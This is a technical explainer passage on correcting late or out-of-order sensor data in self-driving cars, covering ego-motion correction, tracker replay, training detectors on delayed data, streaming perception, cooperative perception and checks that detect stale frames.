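Ego-motion correction shifts old measurements to allow for the car's own movement since capture. The software does not have to guess this movement, because the car's wheel sensors, satellite receiver and inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation, have already recorded it. Each laser point goes through three steps:

1. The software works out when the laser measured the point. In Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design*, each point carries the number of nanoseconds since the first point of the scan, and adding this to the scan's timestamp gives the point's own time.
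2. It looks up the car's pose, meaning its position and orientation, at that time and at the target time. The target is usually the present or the capture time of an image. Stored poses rarely fall on exactly the right moment, so *WNOJ-LIO* (2026), a positioning method that combines LiDAR with an IMU, interpolates between the two nearest.
3. It converts the point from the car's old coordinates to fixed map coordinates, and from there to the car's coordinates at the target time.

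If *T*₀ is the car's pose when the laser measured the point and *T*₁ is its pose at the target time, the measured point *p*₀ becomes:

*p*₁ = *T*₁⁻¹ · *T*₀ · *p*₀

Fan and colleagues combine the two poses into one matrix and use it to move every LiDAR and radar point to the capture time of the camera image. *Semantic sensor fusion* (2020) also converts between the scanner's coordinates and the vehicle's before and after this step, because the motion is recorded for a point on the vehicle other than the scanner's position.

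On a flat road, the calculation needs only the distance the car has moved forwards (Δ*x*) and to the left (Δ*y*), and the angle θ it has turned to the left:

- new forward distance = (*x* − Δ*x*) cos θ + (*y* − Δ*y*) sin θ
- new distance to the left = (*y* − Δ*y*) cos θ − (*x* − Δ*x*) sin θ

In the earlier bend example, the car turned 4 degrees to the left in 0.2 seconds while moving 1.06 metres forwards and 0.04 metres to the left. A parked car that was 30 metres straight ahead in the old scan is now 28.9 metres ahead and 2.1 metres to the right. The correction removes the whole sideways error that could have made the parked car look like an obstacle in the lane.

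### Distortion within one sweep

The same calculation also improves scans that arrive on time. At 72 km/h, the car moves 2 metres during a 100-millisecond sweep. *CATS-V2V* gives this as the maximum distortion at that speed. A wall that the laser passes at both the start and the end of the sweep can appear to have a 2-metre step. Adjusting every point to match the car's position at a single moment removes the step.

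Autoware corrects frames for the car's motion using its speed and turning rate. According to *distortion_corrector*, the documentation for the component that does this, the standard mode uses only forward speed and turning on a flat surface. A three-dimensional mode takes 50% longer but can help when the car drives over a speed bump.

Assuming a constant speed during the sweep introduces little error. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its assumed position is off by only 4 centimetres after 100 milliseconds. After half a second the error is a metre, so correcting a late scan requires a record of how the car moved. *Motion Compensation*, from the LiDAR manufacturer Ouster, describes software that calculates such a record from IMU data, with a pose for every timestamp in the frame.

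*LiDAR의 움직임을 PointCloud에 보상(Motion compensate)하는 방법*, a Korean blog post (엔지니어 설리번, 2022), reproduces Apollo's code for the same task. Apollo interpolates between the LiDAR's poses at the start and end of the sweep to estimate its pose for each point, then adjusts all the points to match the pose at the end. It ignores rotations smaller than about 0.0003 radians because at 70 metres these shift a point by only 2 centimetres, the LiDAR's own accuracy. The poses come from the positioning system, so the satellite-positioning driver must be running, according to Apollo's *Velodyne* documentation.

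Moving the points to the start of the sweep, as CATS-V2V does, removes the distortion equally well.

Unlike delay correction, sweep correction barely depends on the scan's timestamp. It uses the time differences between points, which stay correct even if that timestamp is wrong. At a steady speed, it therefore removes the distortion from a late scan marked as fresh, and walls look straight even though they are in the wrong place.

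### Moving objects

Ego-motion correction works for parked cars because they have not moved since the frame was captured. For a moving vehicle, the corrected position is still off by that vehicle's speed multiplied by the frame's age. The table extends the earlier example of a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a frame 0.2 seconds old.

| Object | Error without correction | Error after ego-motion correction |
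|---|---|---|
| Parked car ahead | 4 m too far away | None |
| Oncoming car at 20 m/s | 8 m too far away | 4 m too far away |
| Car ahead at 20 m/s | None | 4 m too close |
| Car ahead at 25 m/s | 1 m too close | 5 m too close |
| Car approaching from behind at 30 m/s | 2 m too far away | 6 m too far away |

For three of the five objects, the correction alone makes the position less accurate. The distance to a car travelling ahead at the same speed never changed, so the old measurement was right until the software moved it 4 metres closer. A planner that used this result directly could brake for a car that was not getting any closer. The software also has to add the other vehicle's movement, which Wang and colleagues designed their detector to estimate.

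Radar offers a partial solution because it measures how fast an object moves along the line of sight. *Ego-Motion Estimation and Dynamic Motion Separation from 3D Point Clouds* (2023), which combines several scans into one, reports that using this speed to correct positions works well for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car or the opposite direction. A vehicle crossing directly in front has almost no speed along the line of sight, so this method barely corrects its position.

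Some LiDARs sweep their beam back and forth instead of rotating it, and can hit the same vehicle at many moments within a 100-millisecond frame. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time, which smears its laser points over that distance. *Lidar with Velocity* (2021) corrects the points for the car's own motion, then finds moving vehicles in the camera image, picks out their laser points and corrects those points using an estimate of each vehicle's velocity.

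### Why images are harder to shift

A pixel records an object's direction but, unlike a laser point, not its distance, which determines how far the pixel should move to correct for the car's motion. Suppose the car drives 4 metres forwards past two signs, each 5 metres to the side of its path. The sign that was 10 metres ahead shifts by 13 degrees in the image, while the one 50 metres ahead shifts by half a degree. Without knowing the distances, the software can't tell which shift to apply. It can still correct for the camera's rotation, which moves near and far objects by the same angle. Even with the distances, shifting pixels can't fill in a surface that was hidden when the camera took the image.

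Developers therefore usually leave the image unchanged and move the laser points to its capture time. If the camera frame is late, this moves current points back to an earlier moment. Only fixed objects then match the image, and the result describes the road as it was when the camera took the picture. The software still has to update the positions of detected objects to the present.

### Predicting other vehicles forward

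To correct for a late frame, a tracker multiplies an object's estimated speed by the frame's age and adds the result to the object's last known position. Fan and colleagues also assume constant speed when they move hand-labelled boxes to the capture time of each image to train their detector.

If the object has been accelerating or braking at a rate *a* since capture, the position error left after a delay τ is:

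error = ½ × *a* × τ²

The next table applies this to a car that was travelling at 15 metres per second and began braking at 6 metres per second squared just after the last frame.

| Age of frame | Distance covered at a steady 15 m/s | Position error after prediction | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 0.03 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 0.12 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.75 m | 3.0 m/s |
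| 1.0 s | 15.0 m | 3.00 m | 6.0 m/s |

Prediction removes nearly all of the displacement over short delays. At 15 metres per second, the uncorrected box of a 4.5-metre car is off by 0.79 metres, the limit under KITTI's 70% overlap rule, after 53 milliseconds. A predicted box takes about half a second to be off by that much, even under hard braking. However, the prediction error grows with the square of the delay.

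If the car ahead brakes, the prediction places it too far away and moving too fast, and both errors make the planner overestimate the gap. Turning causes a similar sideways error. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and turning at 20 degrees per second accelerates sideways at 3.5 metres per second squared, so a straight-line prediction is 44 centimetres off after half a second.

These figures are based on a correct estimate of the object's speed at capture. In the earlier tracking example, one stale frame left the estimated closing speed 2.4 metres per second too low. Over half a second, that adds 1.2 metres of error, more than the hard braking does. Forward prediction therefore works best when few earlier frames had the wrong timestamp.

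### Measurements that arrive out of order

A late measurement causes a further problem for a tracker that uses several sensors, because the tracker may already have processed newer measurements from the others. Engineers call the late one an out-of-sequence measurement.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends queueing measurements by capture time and predicting the estimate forward to each one in turn. This works until a measurement arrives after the tracker has already passed its capture time. Treating that measurement as current distorts the estimate and can make it jump.

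In the earlier example, a car closing at 20 metres per second is 34 metres away at 300 milliseconds. Suppose a frame captured at 100 milliseconds, which correctly shows the car at 38 metres, arrives at 300 milliseconds. If the tracker treats the frame as current and applies the same smoothing as before, it moves its estimate of the car's distance back to 36 metres and lowers the closing speed to 12 metres per second. The calculated time to collision rises from 1.7 seconds to 3.0. If the tracker instead applies the measurement to the time the frame was captured, the measurement matches its estimate for that time, so the distance and speed estimates stay the same.

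The simplest remedy is to discard late measurements. This does little harm if they are rare and other sensors cover the same area. But if LiDAR results always take 200 milliseconds and radar results take 20, every LiDAR result arrives after a newer radar result. A tracker that discards anything out of order would never use the LiDAR.

**Rewinding and replaying** lets a tracker use late measurements. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) stores a snapshot of all tracks after every update, along with the measurements used in that update. When a measurement arrives late, the tracker returns to the last snapshot from before the measurement was taken, inserts the measurement in time order, and reprocesses everything since that snapshot. *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking* (2023), also from driverless racing, looks up the objects' past states at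 the sensor's timestamp, corrects them, and uses a motion model to project the corrected states to the present.

Replaying takes computing time. If a tracker receives 20 radar results a second, a LiDAR result that is 250 milliseconds late makes it repeat about five radar updates. If ten LiDAR results a second are all that late, the tracker repeats 50 updates a second in addition to its normal 30. An overloaded computer may have caused the delay, and the extra work would then make the delay worse. Developers limit the extra work by storing only a fixed period of history, such as one second in the textbook's example, so anything older is still lost.

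*Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (2017), from Baidu, uses two filters so that the car doesn't have to wait while a delayed measurement is processed. The first uses each IMU reading immediately to estimate the car's own position. The second goes back to the time of the delayed measurement, applies it and replays the stored IMU data up to the present. The first filter then continues from the corrected result.

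**A direct correction** updates the current estimate without repeating the steps in between. The difficulty, as *Weighted Information Filtering, Smoothing, and Out-of-Sequence Measurement Processing* (2020) explains, is that the current estimate and the late measurement are not independent. Both depend on the object's earlier movement, and the tracker has to work out how much an error in the old position says about the current one. For a single position, the rule is:

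change in current estimate = *c* / (*P* + *R*) × (late measurement − old estimate)

Here *P* is the variance (the expected squared error) of the old estimate, *R* is the variance of the measurement, and *c* is the covariance, which measures how closely the errors in the old and current estimates are linked. Suppose *P* and *R* are both 1 square metre and *c* is 0.6 square metres. If the late measurement places the object 1 metre further away than the old estimate did, the old estimate moves by 0.5 metres and the current one by 0.3. The current estimate moves less because the object may have changed speed since then and newer measurements have already corrected part of the error.

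Researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *Efficient delay-tolerant particle filtering* (2010) cites an exact solution by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and later methods that handle longer delays in one step. Its own method saves computation by processing late measurements selectively. MathWorks' *Introduction to Out-of-Sequence Measurement Handling* describes a standard technique called retrodiction, which steps the estimate back to the time of the late measurement, compares the two, and uses the difference to correct the current estimate.

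A good direct correction can give the same result as processing all the data in order, but only under certain conditions. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) notes that the method it uses gives exactly the same result when the motion and measurements follow linear equations. In traffic, the tracker must also decide which detection belongs to which vehicle. If the late frame would have changed one of those matches, adjusting the position afterwards doesn't correct the match, whereas the replay in the LiDAR-radar racing tracker repeats the full tracking cycle, including the matching.

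### Delay handling in Autoware

On cars with several LiDARs, Autoware first merges the scans into one point cloud. According to Autoware's *concatenate_and_time_synchronize_node*, the software waits up to 100 milliseconds by default after the first scan of a group arrives, then merges the scans it has received. It uses the car's motion to move all the points to the earliest timestamp in the group.

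A scan that arrives 200 milliseconds after the others is too late to be grouped with them. The software would have to publish it separately, but by default it does not publish a point cloud older than the last one it published. If one LiDAR is always that late, the car loses all of that sensor's data, and any area that only this LiDAR covers contains no points. The diagnostics do report an error.

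The software also removes the individual point times after correcting the sweep, so later stages have only the timestamp of the whole cloud. This is enough for fixed objects. But if the laser hits an oncoming truck at the end of a 100-millisecond sweep and the cloud is stamped with the sweep's start time, the truck's position is 100 milliseconds newer than its timestamp. If the truck is moving at 15 metres per second, predicting its position forward from that timestamp places it 1.5 metres too far along its path.

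Autoware's object tracker can predict objects forward to the time of its output, but Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* lists this option as off by default. Developers can turn it on for a particular vehicle; otherwise, a later stage has to compensate for the delay. The tracker's diagnostics warn of a delay at 0.5 seconds and report an error at 1.0 seconds.

Autoware uses a direct correction for the car's own position. Its *kalman_filter* keeps a fixed number of past states alongside the current one and compares a late measurement with the state from the matching time. The covariances between the states then determine how much to correct each of them. The method cannot handle a delay longer than the stored history, and a long history takes a lot of memory and computation. If a state consists of six numbers and the filter keeps 50 of them, the covariance matrix has 90,000 entries. That is manageable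 for the car's own position, but separate matrices for a hundred tracked objects would have nine million entries in total.

According to ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer package from autoware_core repo*, the localizer can split one measurement into several smaller updates so that the estimated position doesn't jump when an infrequent measurement arrives.

### What extrapolation cannot recover

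All of these methods correct the positions of objects that a sensor has already measured, so they cannot help with the truck hidden behind the parked van at the junction. Software that treats the hidden area as free road will start the turn even if it has the scan's exact age. To avoid this, it must treat the area as unknown until a newer frame shows what is there.

Prediction also fails when an object changes its behaviour after the last frame. If a pedestrian is standing still at the kerb, the tracker predicts that they will stay there. If they step out immediately after capture and walk at 1.5 metres per second, they are up to 75 centimetres into the road half a second later.

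During a half-second delay, a vehicle that starts to cut in with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared may move sideways by only 25 centimetres. The position error is small, but the prediction still shows the vehicle staying in its lane. At 30 metres per second, the self-driving car travels 15 metres before its planner receives the first sign of the manoeuvre.

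## Training detectors to use late data

Ego-motion correction leaves moving vehicles in their old positions, and a tracker can predict a vehicle's current position only if the detector has found the vehicle. When a late scan conflicts with a current image, the detector may miss it. Training the detector on examples of late data, with the delay given as an input, can make it more tolerant of late data.

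### Time offsets and stale examples at Zoox

Fan and colleagues made two changes to a Zoox detector that combines camera images with LiDAR and radar points. The first gives every point an extra number:

time offset = capture time of the image − capture time of the point

A Zoox camera fires when the laser reaches the end of that camera's field of view, so the laser points in an image are normally slightly older than the image. The offset is the time the image was taken minus the time the point was measured. If the laser measured a point at 480 milliseconds and the camera fired at 500, the offset is +20 milliseconds. If that image arrives late and the detector has to use the one taken at 400, the offset is −80 milliseconds.

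Synchronised training data contains no examples with an offset of −80 milliseconds, so the second change Fan and colleagues made was to add some mismatched examples. For each one, they calculated when the camera should have fired, moved that time at random by up to 100 milliseconds in either direction, and fetched the image closest to the new time. An older image imitates a late camera, and a newer one imitates a late LiDAR. They shifted the radar data separately.

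The table gives F1 scores for the detector with and without this training. In the late-camera tests, every image was 100 milliseconds late.

| Test and detector | Pedestrians | Cars | Cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised, baseline | 28.2% | 52.8% | 32.1% |
| Synchronised, trained on late data | 28.5% | 52.4% | 30.8% |
| Camera late, baseline | 6.3% | 36.6% | 14.1% |
| Camera late, trained on late data | 26.8% | 52.1% | 32.1% |
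| Camera switched off, baseline | 30.1% | 52.9% | 30.9% |

With late images, the baseline found only 5.7% of the pedestrians, down from 37.6%. The detector that had trained on late data found 34.4%.

Training needed very few late examples. The trained detector in the table used 1.25 added examples for every 100 original ones, and a ratio of about 1% worked best. At about 20%, scores fell on both synchronised and late data. The share of mismatched images was even smaller than these ratios, because about half of the added examples had no camera delay. At ten images a second, a shift of less than 50 milliseconds still selects the correct image.

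The baseline did surprisingly badly, given that the software had already corrected the points for the car's own motion and a pedestrian walks only about 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. The baseline also received the time offsets, which may have caused much of the loss because networks often fail on values far outside their training range. Fan and colleagues did not test a detector without the offsets, so the results show that offsets need matching training examples, but not how much an ordinary detector would lose.

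In the last row of the table, the baseline detected pedestrians slightly better without any camera data than with synchronised images. A detector could therefore do well in the late-camera test by learning to ignore late images, and the scores don't show whether this one gained anything from them. A late LiDAR would be a harder test, since Fan and colleagues report that switching off the LiDAR worsened detection much more. They published no scores for it.

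### Predicting velocity inside the detector

Wang and colleagues tested late LiDAR directly. Their method, AsyncBEV, adds a small network to an existing detector just before it fuses the data from the two sensors. ("BEV" stands for bird's-eye view.)

1. The software places the detector's camera and LiDAR features on a map seen from above.
2. Ego-motion correction lines up the fixed objects.
3. The added network compares the two sets of features and predicts a velocity for each cell of the map.
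4. The software multiplies each velocity by the known delay and shifts the late features by the result.

If there is no delay, the shift is zero whatever velocity the network predicts. Wang and colleagues also tried a network that took the delay as an additional input and predicted the shift directly, but it scored lower on both late and synchronised data.

The network can estimate velocity from a late scan because LiDAR detectors usually combine several sweeps, in which a moving vehicle leaves a trail. When Wang and colleagues withheld the current camera features from the velocity network, the score for moving objects fell by only 0.2 points. The estimate therefore comes mostly from the late data, so, like a tracker's prediction, it will be wrong if the vehicle has braked since the last sweep.

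### AsyncBEV compared with simpler corrections

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on nuScenes and reported the nuScenes detection score, or NDS. Half of this score is mAP. The other half is the average of five accuracy scores for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a vehicle is parked:

NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of the five accuracy scores) / 10

The five accuracy scores cover only boxes that match a real object. A detector that misses most objects can still score well on the few it finds, so missed objects lower NDS less than they lower mAP.

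The next table shows results for CMT, a camera-LiDAR detector, with the LiDAR half a second late. Objects slower than 0.2 metres per second count as stationary. The first column of scores shows how much each method lowers the score when the data are synchronised.

| Version of CMT | All objects, no delay (NDS) | Stationary, 0.5 s late (NDS) | Moving, 0.5 s late (NDS) | Moving, 0.5 s late (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
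| Uncorrected | 72.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 9.0 |
| Ego-motion correction | 72.9 | 67.5 | 26.8 | 11.9 |
| Zoox-style time offsets | 70.6 | 64.7 | 37.9 | 27.1 |
| Training on late data alone | 71.5 | 65.4 | 41.5 | 30.0 |
| AsyncBEV, original detector frozen | 73.0 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 27.8 |
| AsyncBEV, detector partly retrained | 72.5 | 67.6 | 43.4 | 32.3 |

With no delay, CMT scored 69.0 NDS on stationary objects and 47.5 on moving ones. Ego-motion correction recovered nearly all of the score lost to delay on stationary objects, but almost none of it on moving ones. AsyncBEV brought the score for moving objects back up to 43.4.

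Training on late data also contributes to this improvement. CMT reached 41.5 on moving objects after training on late data alone, and 39.6 with the velocity network when the rest of the detector was frozen. Each approach recovers most of the loss, and combining them adds a few points.

The velocity calculation matters more for UniBEV, the second detector in the study. With ego-motion correction and training on late data, UniBEV scored 61.1 at a half-second delay. Adding the velocity calculation raised this to 63.3. On synchronised data, the retrained detector scored 63.1 without the velocity calculation and 65.7 with it, compared with 66.7 for the original UniBEV. Most of the remaining drop on synchronised data comes from retraining the detector, since freezing it removed the drop for both CMT and UniBEV.

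In this comparison, the Zoox-style offsets did worse than AsyncBEV and lost 2.3 points on synchronised data. But Wang and colleagues trained every method on delays spread evenly between zero and half a second, so nearly all the examples were late. Fan and colleagues had found that far smaller shares of late data did harm, so the comparison doesn't test their method the way they recommend using it.

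AsyncBEV also helped when the cameras were half a second late. The delay lowered CMT's overall score from 72.9 to 67.5, and AsyncBEV raised it to 72.3. Correcting the late camera frames was also better than ignoring them, which gave a score of 68.1 from LiDAR alone. The benefit over ignoring the late sensor was much larger when the LiDAR was late, as CMT scored 44.7 from cameras alone and 70.0 with AsyncBEV.

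The added network has about 300,000 parameters, compared with 70 million in CMT's camera branch. It slowed CMT from 6.7 to 6.3 frames a second on an A100, a data-centre processor. Even without it, CMT was too slow to process ten scans a second.

The nuScenes dataset excludes badly synchronised scenes, so Wang and colleagues simulated every delay by replacing current frames with older ones from the same recording. One type of sensor was always on time, all six cameras shared the same delay, and the software had access to the length of the delay. On the road, several sensors can be late by different amounts.

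The method also depends on correct timestamps. In the earlier example of a scan stamped on arrival, the gap between the scan and its image was 20 milliseconds according to the timestamps, but the true gap was 210. For a truck moving at 15 metres per second, AsyncBEV would then shift the truck's features by at most 0.3 metres instead of the 3.2 needed. Training on late data might make the detector somewhat more tolerant of this error, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested late data with false timestamps.

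### Scoring results when they are ready

AsyncBEV moves the late sensor's features to the capture time of the other sensor. But the detector runs at 6.3 frames a second, so it needs about 160 milliseconds to process them, and its boxes are out of date when they appear. Research on *streaming perception* includes this computing time in the score, as *Pylot*'s timely accuracy does.

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced a streaming test for detectors. At regular moments, the test compares a detector's latest finished result with the true positions of objects at that moment. A slow detector scores lower because its latest result describes an older scene.

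Li and colleagues applied this test to city driving videos with 30 images a second. Average precision was 38.0 when they ignored computing time and 6.2 when they counted it. Choosing which images to process, tracking objects between detections and predicting where they would move raised it to 17.8. In a simulation with unlimited processors, it reached only 20.3, because more processors let the software start work on every image but each image still takes as long to process.

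They also found that a detector can deliver fresher results by waiting for the next image. Suppose an image arrives every 100 milliseconds and the detector needs 160 milliseconds to process each one. It starts on the first image at time zero and finishes at 160 milliseconds. If it immediately starts on the image captured at 100, the result arrives at 320 milliseconds and is 220 milliseconds old. If it waits for the image captured at 200, the result arrives at 360 milliseconds and is only 160 milliseconds old. When tested at 400 milliseconds, the detector that waited would have a result based on the image from 200 instead of the one from 100.

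Later methods build the prediction into the detector. StreamYOLO is trained to predict the boxes for the next image from the current and previous ones. This can work better than using a tracker to move finished boxes forward, because a tracker cannot predict an object that the detector missed. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) describes extensions of this idea. Some methods, such as Transtreaming, make predictions for several future moments and choose the one that fits the actual delay. For LiDAR, one method processes each sweep in slices as they arrive instead of waiting for the whole sweep.

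Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested camera-based 3D object detectors on nuScenes and found that the same detector could score very differently on different computers. BEVFormer reached a streaming mAP of 31.0% on a fast graphics processor, where it processed 2.4 frames a second, but only 7.4% on an older one, where it processed 0.3 frames a second.

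Slow processing causes two problems in these tests. The boxes arrive late, and the detector receives its past images at irregular intervals, although it was trained on regular ones. Peng and colleagues designed a detector, LASP, that accounts for the actual intervals when it combines past images. It also predicts a short path for each object. When processing finishes, the software measures how long it took and reads each object's position from that point on its path, so it does not need to know the delay in advance. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a vehicle, LASP kept about 80% of the score it achieved without delay.

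Even a short delay matters when the scoring is strict. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) worked with event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking complete images. They found that boxes that had been perfect just 33 milliseconds earlier scored 73.0 mAP on driving data. Scoring in this field usually averages results over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so a slightly misplaced box can fail the stricter thresholds even if the error would hardly affect braking.

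The ChronoFuse detector trains on bounding boxes from 33 milliseconds after its input, so it always predicts 33 milliseconds ahead. It recovers 71% of the accuracy lost to delay on the same driving data and adds less than a millisecond of computing time. However, if an overloaded processor takes 60 milliseconds, ChronoFuse's boxes are still 27 milliseconds out of date, whereas LASP would adjust to the longer delay.

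Streaming tests usually account only for computing time. If a scan spends 200 milliseconds in transmission and the computer timestamps it on arrival, the output of a detector that predicts 33 milliseconds ahead still shows the road as it was well before the scan arrived.

### Late data from other vehicles

Vehicles and roadside units can share sensor features by radio, which lets a car detect objects that its own sensors cannot see. Radio links are slow, so delay has been a central problem in this field for years. *EgoRefine* (2026) lists several learned corrections for this delay, including FFNet, which predicts future features, and CoBEVFlow, which estimates how features move across a map seen from above.

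*Sparse2comm* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as AsyncBEV. The sender uses its last four scans to estimate how its features are moving, and the receiving car multiplies this movement by the delay. The researchers compared their system with eleven others on DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors. The table shows some of these systems' average precision for cars at 50% overlap. In the last column, the shared data were 200 milliseconds late, up to 90% of the features were missing, and the sender's position and direction were slightly wrong.

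| Method | No delay | 200 ms late | Late, incomplete and misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| F-Cooper | 49.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| CoBEVFlow | 66.9 | 60.3 | 37.2 |
| How2comm | 68.8 | 64.4 | 41.4 |
| CoDynTrust | 68.0 | 64.6 | 42.4 |
| Sparse2comm | 69.4 | 64.7 | 58.1 |

A 200-millisecond delay removed almost all the benefit of F-Cooper, an early system that shares complete features. The best methods kept most of the benefit, with hardly any difference between them. When the other faults were added, all eleven competing systems scored below a car that used only its own sensors. Sparse2comm did much better because its designers had also trained it to reconstruct missing features and correct position errors.

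Giving every method the same 200-millisecond delay favours those that send large messages. On a 10-megabit-per-second link, F-Cooper would take about 2.6 seconds to send and process its data. Sparse2comm sends about 1% as much data and would take 96 milliseconds.

Radar's speed measurements may help with longer delays. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) simulated shared data in fog and heavy rain. Their LiDAR-radar system was the most accurate when the data arrived on time but lost accuracy quickly as the delay grew. From 200 to 600 milliseconds, their radar-camera system did best. It uses measured speeds to give moving objects more weight in the fusion, which Yazgan and colleagues think reduces phantoms at old positions. They did not test how much of the advantage came from the speed measurements and how much from leaving out LiDAR, which fog had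 degraded.

Learned predictions can also make detection with late data worse. Yang and colleagues, who counted phantoms in CooperScene recordings, trained a network to predict how shared features would change during the 893-millisecond delay. Its predictions halved the average error in the features. But average precision fell by 6.7 points when the receiving car used them unchecked, because it had no way to separate good predictions from bad ones.

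In Mirror-JEPA, the sender uses its current scan to check the features that the receiver holds. It keeps an exact copy of those features and runs the same prediction network as the receiver. It compares the old and predicted features with its current ones, then tells the receiver which cells to keep, clear or replace with a prediction. Where none of these is good enough, it sends the current features. These updates are small enough to arrive before the next scan.

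When full messages arrived 893 milliseconds late, average precision at 70% ground overlap fell from 47.0 to 34.2. Mirror-JEPA reached 45.3. It also reduced the phantoms in the earlier count from 9,899 to 664. Most of this improvement came from sending changed cells and clearing old ones. A version without prediction produced fewer of these phantoms, 559, but its average precision was slightly lower.

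The test left out computing time and assumed that vehicles exchange their positions instantly. Choosing which cells to send took 126 milliseconds per link, longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans, but Yang and colleagues expect more efficient code to avoid most of that computation.

Other recent designs limit the harm from bad predictions without checking them against a current scan. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) first corrects the shared features only for the vehicles' known positions. A network then adds a motion correction and controls how strongly to apply it. *EgoRefine* points out that earlier methods correct the delay and fuse the data in separate steps, so the fusion step does not use what the correction step learned about the data.

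All these methods depend on the delay, which the receiving car calculates by comparing the sender's timestamp with its own clock. Wang and colleagues note that the clocks of separate vehicles and roadside units are hard to synchronise. If the two clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, the methods will misplace a car travelling at 15 metres per second by 1.5 metres, even if they estimate its velocity perfectly.

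## Detecting stale data and deciding what to do with it

The corrections described so far work only if the software has an accurate age for each frame. A driving system therefore needs checks that can detect a late frame even when its timestamp is wrong, and a rule for how the car should respond.

### Simple checks

The simplest check subtracts a frame's timestamp from the current time to get its age, and rejects the frame if it is older than a set limit. A limit of 150 milliseconds would reject the earlier scan that arrived 200 milliseconds late with a correct timestamp, because that scan is 230 milliseconds old on arrival. If the computer timestamps the scan on arrival instead, the scan appears to be new and the check accepts it.

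The same subtraction can expose a clock jump if the software also rejects frames with timestamps later than the current time. In the earlier example of a LiDAR clock 200 milliseconds ahead, the scan arrived at 130 milliseconds with a timestamp of 300, so its apparent age was −170 milliseconds. The check has to run on arrival, because by the time the software has paired the scan with an image, at 340 milliseconds, the apparent age is 40 milliseconds, which looks normal.

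A sequence counter is a number that the sensor increases by one for each frame. A repeated number indicates a repeated frame, and a gap indicates a lost one. The counter alone cannot detect a delay, because delayed frames still arrive in order, or a stuck sensor that puts new numbers on an old image.

A counter could have exposed the attack in Shahriar and colleagues' Autoware simulation. The attack published each old scan just before the genuine one was due but didn't block the genuine scans, so the software received about twice as many messages as normal. But an attacker who can imitate a sensor can also fake counter values. Shahriar and colleagues therefore recommend cryptographic signatures that cover the timestamp, which the sensor should take from a hardware clock.

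A missing-message timer raises an alarm if the next frame does not arrive in time. It uses only the receiver's clock, so wrong timestamps do not affect it. If scans normally arrive every 100 milliseconds, a sudden 200-millisecond delay leaves a 300-millisecond gap and sets off the alarm. But if all later scans are late by the same amount, they again arrive 100 milliseconds apart and the timer raises no further alarm. A delay that grows by 10 milliseconds per scan never triggers a 150-millisecond timer, although it reaches 200 milliseconds after 20 scans.

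Comparing the counter with the receiver's clock mostly solves this problem. If scan 0 arrived at 30 milliseconds, scan 50 should arrive at about 5,030. If it arrives at 5,230, it is 200 milliseconds late, whatever its timestamp. This comparison misses a delay that was already present at scan 0. It also needs regular adjustment, because the sensor's clock and the receiver's drift apart.

Clock monitoring compares the sensors' shared time with another source, such as satellite time or the computer's own clock. Shahriar and colleagues point out that gPTP, the protocol that synchronizes the clocks, has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so an attacker can pose as the grandmaster, the reference clock. All the sensors would then follow the same false time, and only an outside clock could reveal the error.

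The software can also estimate the car's movement from successive scans and compare it with readings from the wheel and inertial sensors. At 20 metres per second, a repeated scan shows no movement while the wheels have covered 2 metres. A steady delay is harder to detect, because on a straight road at constant speed an old scan gives the same speed as a new one. But if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, scans stamped 200 milliseconds too late show a speed 1.2 metres per second higher than the wheels do. The comparison can't reveal stale scans when the car is standing still, as it was in the first example, where it was waiting at a junction.

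| Check | Late, correct timestamp | Late, stamped on arrival | Clock jump | Old frame repeated as new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age, on arrival | Yes | No | Yes, if it rejects future timestamps | No |
| Sequence counter | No | No | No | Yes, unless the sensor itself is stuck |
| Missing-message timer | When the delay begins | When the delay begins | No | No |
| Counter against arrival time | Yes, unless late from the start | Yes, unless late from the start | No | Yes, unless the sensor itself is stuck |
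| Clock monitoring | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wheel and inertial sensors | No | When the delay or the car's motion changes | At the jump, or when the car's motion changes | When the car is moving |

The last check matches readings by timestamp, so it passes a late frame whose timestamp is correct, but the age limit already catches that case. Stamping frames on arrival is the hardest fault to detect with simple checks because the clock, the frame order and, once the delay is steady, the frame spacing are all correct.

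### Comparing the camera with the LiDAR

A late scan marked as fresh still shows moving objects in different places from the current image, but many defences against sensor attacks do not check for this mismatch. PercepGuard, for example, checks whether an object moves as its type should. Shahriar and colleagues explain that a replayed scan passes this check because the movement in it is plausible.

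One detector checks for disagreement between camera images and LiDAR scans. A neural network converts each image and each scan into a list of numbers, and images and scans from the same moment should produce similar lists. Comparing the last three images with the last three scans gives nine similarity scores. A one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained only on normal examples, then classifies the pattern of scores as normal or abnormal.

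The measure of success is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the fault detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

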